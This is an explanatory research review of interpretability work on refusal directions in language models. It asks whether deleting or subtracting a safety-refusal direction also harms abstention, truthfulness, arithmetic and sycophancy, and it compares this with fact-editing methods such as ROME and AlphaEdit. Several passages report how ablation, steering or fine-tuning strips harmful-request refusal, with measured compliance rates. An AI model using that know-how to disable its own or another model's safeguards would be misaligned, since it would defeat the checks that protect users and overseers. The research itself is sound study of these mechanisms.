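Suppose a user asks which secret society controls the weather. To answer truthfully, a model has to contradict the question and say that none does. A refusal also goes against what the user asked for. If the model uses some of the same computation to refuse requests and to correct false premises, removing refusal will make it more likely to accept false premises.

The benchmark's scoring rule provides a second possible link. *TruthfulQA* (2021) counts an answer as truthful if it contains no false claims. "No comment" and "I don't know" therefore count as truthful even when the model could have answered correctly, and a model that output "No comment" for every question would score perfectly on truthfulness. To catch this, the benchmark also measures how informative the answers are.

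Under this rule, a model's score can fall without the model losing any knowledge. For example, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions truthfully, declines 10 and gets 30 wrong scores 70%. If an edit makes it attempt the 10 questions it used to decline, and it gets half of them right, its score falls to 65%.

This can't be the main reason for the losses that Arditi and colleagues measured, because they used a multiple-choice version of the test. That version measures how much probability a model gives to the true answers on a list, so a model gets no credit for declining unless the list includes that option. The edit must have changed how the models divided probability among the listed answers. It could still have done so by making them less likely to contradict a question, since the true answers often deny what the question assumes.

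Arditi and colleagues also point out that TruthfulQA scores fall when people remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning (further training). Fine-tuning doesn't delete a chosen direction, so an impure direction or an abnormal zero can't explain that loss. Both methods make the model stop refusing, which supports a direct effect, although further training could also make a model less truthful for other reasons.

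Switching to the direction learned by Wollschläger and colleagues cut the average TruthfulQA loss from 5.6 points to 3.1 without weakening the effect on refusal. So at most about 55% of the original loss was an unavoidable result of losing refusal.

Comparing individual questions would give a better estimate. If the loss is a direct effect, it should be largest on questions with false premises or about conspiracies and stereotypes, and much smaller on questions about nutrition, for example.

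### Do refusing and not knowing share a direction?

Chat models also decline harmless questions that they can't answer. If this behavior depends on the refusal direction, deleting the direction should make models guess more often and invent more facts.

Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four prompts to compare the two behaviors. In each set, two prompts should be declined, one because the model can't have the information and the other because it shouldn't provide it. Each has a nearly identical partner that the model can answer. For example, the first two prompts might request the phone numbers of a person who doesn't exist and a real private individual, while their partners request harmless, available information. The researchers tested three chat models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, plus a copy of each they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only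 the sets on which all six models declined and answered as intended.

The difference in means between declined prompts and their partners gives one direction for knowledge refusal and one for safety refusal. The two directions' overlap peaked between 0.699 and 0.794, depending on the model, while random directions would typically overlap by less than 0.02. Deleting the safety direction would remove 49 to 63% of a pure knowledge-refusal signal, since the fraction removed is the square of the overlap.

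Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them. This follows from the overlap, so it isn't additional evidence. If two unit vectors have an overlap of 0.794, each always has a component of √((1 + 0.794)/2), or 0.947, along that line.

But the two kinds of refusal aren't interchangeable. The researchers trained classifiers on activations to distinguish declined prompts from the prompts they were paired with, then tested each classifier on the other kind of refusal. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

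| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on safety refusal | Accuracy on knowledge refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | 0.82–0.86 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Knowledge refusal | 0.58–0.63 | 0.95–0.96 |

Safety classifiers worked about as well on knowledge refusals as on safety refusals, but knowledge classifiers did little better than chance on safety refusals. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusal relies more on the shared part, while knowledge refusal relies more on a check of whether the question has a supported answer. They propose that a model's earlier layers determine that it will decline, and its last layers then specify the reason. In one of the further-trained models, the shared direction promoted words like "sorry" and suppressed words like "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words like "illegal" and "privacy" from words like "presently".

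To test whether the directions affect behavior, the researchers added them to activations on prompts that the models normally answer. Both directions generally increased refusals in the further-trained models. The effect was strongest in Llama, moderate in Qwen and weaker in Gemma. In one example, adding the part specific to knowledge refusal made the model cite a lack of information, while adding the part specific to safety refusal made it cite safety.

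These experiments only added directions, so they don't show that deleting the safety direction would stop a model from admitting ignorance. Adding a direction can cause refusal even if the model doesn't normally need that direction to decline that kind of question.

The choice of topics may also exaggerate the overlap. The 20 topics include access to personal data, cybersecurity abuse and manipulation, so some of the "knowledge" prompts could trigger safety refusal too. For example, a request for an invented person's phone number has no answer, but it also seeks private information. Son and colleagues found the same pattern in another matched set, but that set came from a safety benchmark.

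Directions estimated from a wider range of refusals overlap less. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimated directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice, vague questions and requests that exceed a model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically overlapped by 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost perpendicular. The safety-related directions formed one cluster, and those for vague or impossible requests formed another.

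The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, networks that split an activation into many rarely active features. They found a small core of features active across all categories and many others specific to one or a few. Adding any of the 11 directions usually made the models refuse nearly everything, but the explanations differed. For example, a direction estimated from incomplete requests produced short replies expressing confusion, while one estimated from questions that treat the model as human produced replies emphasizing that it isn't human.

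### What happens when researchers suppress one of them?

Abstention and refusal can affect each other even when their directions differ. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimated an abstention direction using only harmless questions, which either had no answer in the accompanying text, were unsolvable math problems, or had false premises. They found a direction for each type and extracted the main component the three shared.

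In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, adding the shared abstention direction caused the models to abstain on 88 to 93% of trivia questions that they had previously answered. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra), all three models responded that no such person existed. With the refusal direction added instead, Llama 3.1 8B responded that it couldn't provide information on that. The abstention direction therefore produces the kind of premise rejection that TruthfulQA rewards, although here the premise was true.

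This direction overlapped with the refusal direction by 0.25 to 0.68. When the researchers subtracted it from activations on harmful requests, the share that the models didn't refuse rose from nearly zero to between 72 and 100%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size barely changed refusal. So a direction estimated entirely from harmless questions can control safety refusal as well as abstention.

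Lim and colleagues then removed the part of the abstention direction that lay along the refusal direction and repeated the experiment. The effect became much weaker in Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B but didn't disappear. It hardly changed in Llama 3.1 8B, which didn't refuse 88% of harmful requests before the removal and 87% after. In two other models trained from the same Llama base, the rate fell from 97% to 96% and from 91% to 79%.

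Overlapping directions therefore can't be the whole explanation. A change perpendicular to the refusal direction can still affect what later layers write along that direction. This is shared machinery in the stricter sense, because one behavior depends on computation that also serves the other. The experiment doesn't identify that computation. Lim and colleagues also found that their direction made models withhold answers in ordinary conversation, so it may represent a general reluctance to answer.

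Abstention is also easier to disrupt than refusal. On unanswerable questions that the models had all declined, subtracting the abstention direction cut the abstention rate to 7–22%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size also cut it, to 58–82%. This comparison includes two older models and uses one random vector per model. It suggests that when an edited model admits ignorance less often, the size of the edit may be part of the cause, regardless of what the direction represents.

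Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied the reverse, how the refusal direction affects abstention. They compared three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a conflict with human values, such as a harmful request. For each reason, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the critical phrase. For example, an ambiguous question might ask when the film *Casino Royale* came out, while its partner specifies the 2006 film.

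In Qwen3 4B, the refusal direction overlapped only slightly with the directions for missing knowledge (0.19) and ambiguity (0.09). Steering along the refusal direction still changed how often the model abstained for those two reasons. Steering along the ambiguity direction affected abstention due to missing knowledge but not safety refusal.

One of their examples shows how this could cause hallucination. The researchers asked who plays a nonexistent character in a film. The unedited model wrote in its chain of thought that it didn't recall her. After they subtracted the refusal direction, it called her one of the main characters and named an actress it had made up.

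But subtraction can have much larger side effects than deletion when two directions barely overlap. Suppose the overlap is 0.19 and the activation contains a missing-knowledge signal of strength 2 and nothing else along the refusal direction. Subtracting 10 units of the refusal direction lowers that signal by 10 × 0.19, or 1.9, which nearly erases it. Deleting the refusal direction lowers it by only 0.19² × 2, or about 0.07. The effects that Lim and Itai and colleagues found might therefore be much weaker, or absent, after directional ablation.

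### When researchers delete the safety direction

Aaliyan (2026), in *Two Refusals or One?*, found that deleting the safety-refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B did not make the model abstain less often when it lacked knowledge. The directions for safety refusal and abstention had an average overlap of 0.049 across layers, with a maximum of 0.183. Deleting the safety direction reduced refusal of harmful requests from 98% to 16%, while abstention went from 82% to 88%, a change small enough to be chance. Abstention should have fallen if it relied heavily on that direction.

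Joad and colleagues found something similar for other kinds of refusal. After they deleted a safety direction, models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were vague, unanswerable or beyond their abilities, or that treated them as human. The researchers describe these refusals as largely intact and say that most safety refusals disappeared.

Their other figures are hard to reconcile with that description. On a test set that pooled all 11 categories, deleting the same safety direction eliminated only 1.8 to 14.1% of refusals, depending on the model. Deleting a direction estimated from a mixture of all the categories eliminated 70 to 87%. This suggests that different kinds of refusal share something, but a direction estimated from safety refusals alone may capture only part of it.

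The table compares the overlaps between abstention and safety refusal. The last column shows the share of a pure abstention signal that deleting the refusal direction would remove.

| Study | Reason for abstaining | Overlap | Signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Missing knowledge, often on sensitive topics | 0.70 to 0.79 | 49–63% |
| Lim and colleagues | Common part of three kinds of unanswerable question | 0.25 to 0.68 | 6–46% |
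| Itai and colleagues | Missing knowledge | 0.19 | 4% |
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguous question | 0.09 | 1% |
| Aaliyan | Missing knowledge | At most 0.18 | At most 3% |

Differences between models can't account for this range, because Son and colleagues found an overlap of 0.71 in Gemma 2 9B and Aaliyan found 0.12 in the same model. One difference between the studies is that Son and colleagues report the overlap at the layer where it was largest, whereas Aaliyan's figure for Gemma comes from the layer with the strongest safety direction.

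The prompts probably matter too. In each of Son and colleagues' sets, the knowledge and safety prompts share a topic and similar wording. Itai and colleagues also matched each prompt closely with its partner, but their knowledge questions covered different subjects from their harmful requests, and they found low overlap.

Shared topics could inflate the overlap if both directions pick up a contrast between sensitive and ordinary subjects. Different topics could also hide a real overlap by adding unrelated features to each direction. If half of each direction's squared length comes from a common component and the rest is unrelated, their overlap is only 0.5.

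Deletion experiments can avoid some of this ambiguity because they measure what the model does. Aaliyan's result is evidence against the idea that removing safety refusal generally stops models from admitting ignorance, but the main experiment covers only one model. Repeating it with Son and colleagues' prompts would show whether the high overlap affects the model's behavior.

### A default of not answering

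*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, Transformer Circuits Thread) proposes a mechanism for abstention, based on tracing how groups of features influence one another in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features that represent a familiar person or topic suppress this group, which lets the model answer.

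When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the "can't answer" features stay active because the name is unfamiliar, and the model replies with an apology that it has no record of him. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features. Activating the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty. These results are consistent with the earlier paper *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), which found directions that may encode whether a model recognizes the film, city, player or song it is asked about.

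The same mechanism could explain some ordinary hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. Features for known entities were weakly active, presumably because the model had learned his name but not which papers he wrote. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer.

The account is incomplete. The interventions had interesting effects only when they were much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the features for unfamiliar names also wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

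Harmful requests can also lead the same model to apologize, but by a different route that starts from different information. Features for particular dangers activate more general "harmful request" features, which activate refusal features.

This could explain why deleting a safety direction leaves abstention intact. If the direction carries information from the harmful-request route before the routes meet, the "can't answer" features can still cause the model to abstain. If it carries a signal that both routes need, deleting it should disrupt both behaviors. Lindsey and colleagues didn't test which is true, and the answer may differ between models. Son and colleagues' results fit the second possibility better, since the overlap they found was already high in the early and middle layers.

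### Does shared machinery explain sycophancy or lost arithmetic?

Lindsey and colleagues found that the "can't answer" features also activate when the assistant corrects or questions a user's assumptions. Weakening these features could therefore make a model invent more facts, accept more misconceptions, and agree with users more readily. That would fit the increase in sycophancy that Siu and colleagues measured after removing refusal.

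For sycophancy, this is still a conjecture. It requires the refusal direction to overlap with these features or feed into them, which none of these experiments measured. Sycophancy could also rise because the direction contains some other feature, such as a formal or cautious tone. A better test would take a model whose refusal direction has been removed and restore the "can't answer" features to their usual activity. If sycophancy then fell while the model kept complying with harmful requests, those features would explain at least some of the increase.

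The explanation works less well for mathematics. Every GSM8K problem has an answer, so declining is always marked wrong. A model that became less willing to decline should score the same or slightly better, but Qwen 7B's score fell by 6.3 points.

Du and Hu provide the most direct evidence on abstention in mathematics and code. Their direction for recognizing impossible questions could be used to pick out the impossible question from a pair, one answerable and one impossible, about 94% of the time, based on activations from before the model wrote anything. Yet the models often answered the impossible questions, for example by giving a value for cot(−540°), which is undefined. A forum post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, describes a similar separation in Llama 3.1 8B between recognizing whether a question has an answer and tending to abstain.

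Du and Hu then estimated a second direction by comparing two groups of impossible questions, those where the model pointed out the problem and those it answered as if nothing were wrong. This direction overlapped with the safety-refusal direction by only 0.08, and the models' responses to impossible questions contained almost no standard refusals. Adding or subtracting the second direction changed how often some models pointed out the problem. In the clearest cases, the change was 33 to 52 percentage points larger than with a random direction. Recognizing an impossible calculation therefore seems to depend little on the mechanism for safety refusal.

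Lim and colleagues' results suggest a somewhat closer connection, because the abstention direction that weakened safety refusal was derived partly from unsolvable math problems. But those problems also test whether a model notices that there is no answer, which is different from calculating an answer correctly.

Self-correction in reasoning models is a more plausible link to mathematics. If the doubt that makes a model redo a step relied on some of the same mechanisms as admitting ignorance, deleting the refusal direction could leave more mistakes uncorrected, especially in long chains of thought. In Itai and colleagues' example of the invented actress, the edit removed the model's doubt from its chain of thought as well as its final answer, which hints at this link. However, that was one question about a film, and they subtracted the direction instead of deleting it.

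Researchers could test this idea by giving a reasoning model the same math problems before and after deleting its refusal direction, and counting how often it makes a mistake and how often it corrects one. If refusal and self-correction share machinery for doubt, the edited model should make about as many initial mistakes but correct fewer of them. More initial mistakes, with the same proportion corrected, would mean the loss has another cause.

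## What do edits to single facts show about side effects?

A few edits to single facts do little measurable harm to a model's general abilities, but hundreds or thousands can destroy the model. That collapse happens because changes accumulate in the weights, which doesn't occur when one behavioral direction is deleted. The location of an edit's side effects is more relevant to behavioral directions. An edit mostly disturbs inputs that overlap with its target, and general tests may contain few of those.

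### How a fact edit works

Model editing changes a small part of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one factual question. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a well-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. It used causal tracing, which scrambles the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the right answer, and then restores one internal activation at a time. Scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points, mostly through the MLPs.

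ROME therefore treats the second weight matrix of one MLP, W, as a lookup table. The input to W is a key k that identifies the subject, and the output Wk is the value that the MLP adds to the residual stream. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the subject's key, k\*, by averaging the input to W at the last token of the name, with various short texts in front of it.
2. Search for a value, v\*, that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a".
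3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*:

W' = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The matrix C describes which inputs W usually receives, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added term has rank one, which means that it can only add some multiple of a single vector, v\* − Wk\*, to the output. For any other input k, that multiple is

g(k) = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

It equals 1 for the edited subject and 0 for an input that doesn't overlap with k\* in this sense. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that are common in ordinary text, so the overlap depends more on what distinguishes the subject.

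### Where each kind of edit spills over

Directional ablation of the same matrix is also a rank-one change:

W' = (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

Ablating the direction r̂ changes a layer's output for input k by −(r̂ᵀWk)r̂. This formula contains no chosen key, so ablation applies to every input. The size of the change depends on how large the layer's original output was along r̂, whatever the input is about.

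As an example with invented numbers, suppose a layer has two-dimensional keys and outputs, and that C is the identity matrix, so g(k) is an ordinary overlap. The key is (1, 0) for Pierre Curie, (0.6, 0.8) for Robert Millikan, another physicist, and (0, 1) for Mount Everest. A fact edit adds (0, 5) to the output for Curie, while ablation deletes the first coordinate of every output.

| Subject | Overlap with Curie's key | Original output | After the fact edit | After ablation |
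|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Millikan | 0.6 | (0, 4) | (0, 7) | (0, 4) |
| Everest | 0 | (−3, 5) | (−3, 5) | (0, 5) |

The fact edit also changes the output for Millikan, whose key resembles Curie's, but not for Everest. Ablation changes the output for Everest but not for Millikan, because the layer wrote something along r̂ for Everest and nothing along it for Millikan. In practice ablation also affects more of the model, since it applies to everything that writes to the residual stream, while ROME changes one matrix in one layer.

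Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact to measure whether editing a fact about one subject also changes the model's answers about similar subjects. After an edit such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", the test checks whether the model still prefers the original answer for subjects like Millikan. GPT-2 XL did so 78.1% of the time before editing and 75.4% after a ROME edit. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the figure fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered GPT-2 XL's score much more, to 40.4%.

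An older test on randomly chosen facts showed no damage from ROME, with accuracy at 24.2% before and after editing. Meng and colleagues point out that this test is insensitive, because unintended changes are most likely in facts about related subjects.

### What happens after many edits?

Those figures describe one edit at a time. Keeping a model up to date by editing would take many edits, and early methods worked badly when applied repeatedly. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied four methods to GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-parameter Llama models, then tested the edited models on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarization and sentiment analysis. Scores fluctuated but tended to fall as the number of edits grew. The most damaging method, which changes the weights of individual neurons linked to a fact, brought every score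 close to zero after a single edit.

Gu and colleagues attribute the losses to excessive weight changes that overfit the model to the new facts. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the entries in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value, and after 15 edits, 73% had. The changes therefore accumulate, but that alone doesn't show that overfitting causes the losses.

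Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the 40% of weight changes that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. This retained over 94% of the edits' effectiveness and preserved abilities better on most tasks, though sentiment analysis remained a problem.

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives more detailed scores. The table shows its results for the base version of Llama 2 7B, in percent. MEMIT is an extension of ROME that spreads each change over several layers.

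| Number of edits | ROME, MMLU | ROME, GSM8K | MEMIT, MMLU | MEMIT, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 14.4 | 45.9 | 14.4 |
| 1 | 45.8 | 15.3 | 45.9 | 14.6 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 14.9 | 45.8 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 4.2 | 45.7 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 44.3 | 9.9 |

An MMLU score near zero is far below the 25% that guessing would give, so the edited model had stopped producing usable answers, which forgetting facts alone would not explain. Li and colleagues call this the muting effect, because heavily edited models responded to any input with an empty string or random characters. On one arithmetic problem, whose answer is 366, the model was still correct after 10 ROME edits. After 50 it wrote fluent but wrong working and answered 9, and after 100 it was mute.

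The number of edits that ruins a model's performance depends on the method and the model. With a third method, PMET, Llama 2 7B still scored 45.7% on MMLU after 1,000 edits, but Mistral 7B dropped from 62.0% after 10 edits to zero after 20.

Li and colleagues' scores only weakly support their conclusion that larger models resist editing better. They compared Pythia models, which score close to chance on MMLU even before editing. After ten ROME edits, the models with 160 and 410 million parameters scored zero. The 1-billion-parameter model still scored 25.5%, but the 12-billion-parameter model scored 2.6%.

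They also conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, slows the decline, but here too the results are mixed. After 100 MEMIT edits, the chat version of Llama 2 had lost less on GSM8K than the base version. After the same number of edits to Mistral, the base model scored 24.6% on MMLU and the instruction-tuned model scored zero.

A model damaged by edits can seem to recover on a safety benchmark. When Li and colleagues edited the Llama 2 chat model with ROME, its TruthfulQA score fell from 30.2% to 25.0% after 50 edits, then rose to 29.7% after 100, when its MMLU score was almost zero. They suspect that such rises reflect disruption of the model's knowledge rather than an improvement.

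### Confining an edit to unused directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent side effects through the algebra of the edit itself. Suppose the columns of a matrix K₀ are the keys of facts that should stay the same. An edit Δ leaves all of those facts alone if ΔK₀ = 0. To ensure this, AlphaEdit finds the directions that the preserved keys don't use, known as the null space, and builds a matrix P that projects onto them. Since PK₀ = 0,

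(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer's outputs for the preserved facts don't change, however large Δ is.

In practice, the guarantee is only approximate. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Because the keys for these facts collectively use almost every direction at least a little, the researchers count a direction as unused if the keys' total use of it falls below a small cutoff. The guarantee also covers only knowledge that the sample represents.

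Protecting some inputs can also increase the spillover onto others. In the earlier example, suppose researchers want to edit Millikan, whose key is (0.6, 0.8), and protect Everest, whose key is (0, 1). An ordinary edit would apply 0.8 of the change to Everest and 0.6 of it to Curie, whose key is (1, 0). To protect Everest, the edit can use only the first coordinate, which is 0.6 for Millikan. The edit must then be 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as strong to have its full effect on Millikan, so Curie receives about 1.67 times the intended change. AlphaEdit limits this amplification by penalizing large changes.

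The measured benefit is nevertheless large. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits, in percent.

| Method | New answer preferred | Also when reworded | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit did best on every measure, but the score for similar subjects still fell by more than 21 points. Preserving a broad sample of knowledge therefore did not fully protect the facts closest to the edits.

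Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced most of these figures but found that the method's advantage was uneven on newer models such as Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. They attribute this to assumptions about model architecture. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and degraded after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also damaged refusal behavior on XSTest, a safety benchmark. Removing refusal can damage other behavior, and this result shows that edits aimed at something else can also damage refusal.

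### Why do edits accumulate?

The number of separate updates matters more than the number of facts changed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, compared making edits one at a time with computing them as a batch. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 sequential edits, while batch editing still worked after 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan may have found AlphaEdit more durable because they edited facts in groups of 100, so 3,000 edits required only 30 updates.

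Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the weights can drift. If each edit ignores earlier ones, the upper bound on the total change grows in proportion to the number of edits. If each edit takes account of earlier keys, as in AlphaEdit, the bound grows with the logarithm of that number. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 edits multiplies the first bound by 10 and the second by about 1.3. A batch calculation has a fixed bound.

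These are worst cases, and they assume that the keys and the required changes stay a reasonable size, which stops being true as a model collapses. But the experiments followed the same order. In one run that accounted for earlier edits, the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as accuracy on a sentiment test fell.

Liu and colleagues then derived a way to make edits one at a time with the same result as making them in a batch. With it, Qwen3 8B's MMLU score was 72.5% after 1,000 edits and 70.5% after 10,000, so the muting that Li and colleagues saw is not inevitable. The model did worse on specific facts, scoring 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000 on CounterFact prompts that the edits should not have affected.

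An edit's side effects depend on where it changes the weights as well as on how much it changes them. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) link a model's general abilities to the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most. Repeated edits gradually disrupted those directions, and general abilities declined as well. Protecting the directions from edits preserved much of the models' ability, even in tests with up to 20,000 edits.

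Other recent results are less favorable to the early remedies. Liu and colleagues found that RECT and similar corrections postponed collapse by only a few hundred edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested edits to Qwen 2.5 7B that insert free text instead of short facts. With RECT, accuracy on three language tasks fell to nearly zero after 100 edits, while with the paper's own method it stayed near its original level after 500.

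Another approach makes each edit apply to fewer inputs. *EngramEdit* (2026) edits models that store vectors for specific short token sequences. It changes only selected vectors and penalizes large changes to those the model uses often. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. Directional ablation has no comparable restriction unless researchers add one through conditional steering.

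Edits can change a model's behavior without changing its benchmark score. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen 2.5 7B with a cautious form of fine-tuning, which left its MMLU score the same to four decimal places. Anand then gave the model passages that contradicted unedited facts and measured how strongly it favored its remembered answer over the passage's. This preference varied 36% less from fact to fact than before the edits, which Anand interprets as a loss of the ability to judge which documents to believe.

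Conversely, testing only the edited facts can miss damage to a model's general abilities. In three of Anand's five combinations of model and method, MMLU scores fell to chance even though every edit succeeded.

### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

ROME rests on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much information each layer's MLP carried, then edited various layers with ROME.

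Tracing did not predict where editing worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages may understate how much tracing can explain, because ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The conclusion also held when they scored edits by how little they affected similar subjects.

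One possible explanation is that a transformer builds up information gradually across its layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to. They tested only short factual prompts, on models with at most 6 billion parameters.

### Which lessons apply to behavioral directions?

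Hase and colleagues' result suggests that where a behavior is easiest to read should not be the only basis for choosing where to ablate. The layer whose activations most clearly separate harmful from harmless requests may not be the one where removing the direction works best or does the least damage. This is an analogy, since they studied facts, but it supports the practice of testing candidate refusal directions by intervening with them.

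Like fact editing, ablation needs to be tested on inputs close to the target. For ablation, the closest inputs are those whose activations have a large component along r̂. Their subject may be unrelated to refusal, so a test set chosen by topic could miss them.

Methods similar to null-space editing exist for behavioral directions, such as learning a direction with a penalty for side effects. All of these methods protect the examples researchers supply, but AlphaEdit's losses on similar subjects suggest that the protection may not extend far beyond them.

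Collapse through accumulation does not carry over. Each fact edit adds a new term to the weights, and the terms can build up without limit. Deleting the same direction a second time does nothing, because the first deletion left no component to remove. Ablation also can't make the weights grow. If ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, then

‖W'‖² = ‖W‖² − ‖r̂ᵀW‖²

so deletion can only reduce it. Smaller weights don't guarantee that deletion is harmless, but the runaway growth that Liu and colleagues describe can't occur.

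It is fairer to compare one deletion with one fact edit. A single ROME edit changed Llama 2 7B's MMLU score by 0.1 points and raised its GSM8K score by 0.9, which is probably noise. Most of the chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested also changed little after one deletion, but Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K. Accumulated edits can't explain that loss, because it followed a single deletion.

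## Can side effects be predicted before a direction is changed?

Researchers can roughly predict some side effects of adding a direction. The best forecasts usually get the sign of a large effect right but are less accurate about its size. The experiments below add or subtract directions, so their results apply only indirectly to deletion.

People can use predictions of side effects to check an edit before making it and to test explanations of the damage. For example, if overlapping directions cause side effects, measured overlaps should predict which behaviors will change.

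### Side effects across 67 behaviors

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied 67 behaviors in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The behaviors include asking clarifying questions, using analogies, documenting code and refusing borderline requests. For each behavior, they estimated a difference-in-means direction and added varying amounts of it, some negative, at one middle layer. They kept the directions that reliably changed the intended behavior, about 50 per model.

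Another language model then scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers fitted a line to the scores for each behavior and calculated how much the score changed over the range of strengths at which the tested model still wrote coherent text.

Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, with a typical size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma 3 4B was 1.09 points, when steering the model to explain its policies more clearly also made it offer more unrequested suggestions. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, but that control covered only six cases.

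Directions other than refusal also have side effects, sometimes more than safety directions do. In Gemma 3 4B, steering the model's initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed nine.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Many directions made answers either terser or more elaborate, with more examples and explanation. Some side effects may therefore come from a general change in how the model answers rather than from a separate overlap between each pair of behaviors. But about half of the significant effects stayed largely the same after the researchers removed this pattern from the data.

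### Why similar directions are a poor guide

Side effects often depend on which of two behaviors is changed. The obvious predictor, the cosine between the two behaviors' directions, can't capture this because it is the same in either order. When two behaviors significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, making the model more thorough also made it disclose uncertainty more, but making it disclose uncertainty more made it less thorough.

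For behaviors left out of the fit, cosine similarity explained 19% of the variation in side effects in Qwen and 6% or less in the two Gemma models. The best of several refinements explained 23%. A direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its effect on refusal, so a low value is not evidence that steering will leave refusal unchanged.

This doesn't rule out overlap as the cause. What matters in the overlap formula is the angle between the changed direction and the direction that a later layer reads along, and the direction that produces a behavior may differ from the one that later layers read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has these two behaviors:

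| Behavior | Direction added to increase it | Direction later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.5, 1) |

Adding the thoroughness direction changes the uncertainty reading by 1×0.5 + 0×1 = 0.5, but adding the uncertainty direction changes the thoroughness reading by 0.6×1 − 0.8×1 = −0.2. Each direction still increases its own behavior, and the cosine between the directions is 0.6 in both cases.

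### Forecasting from ordinary text

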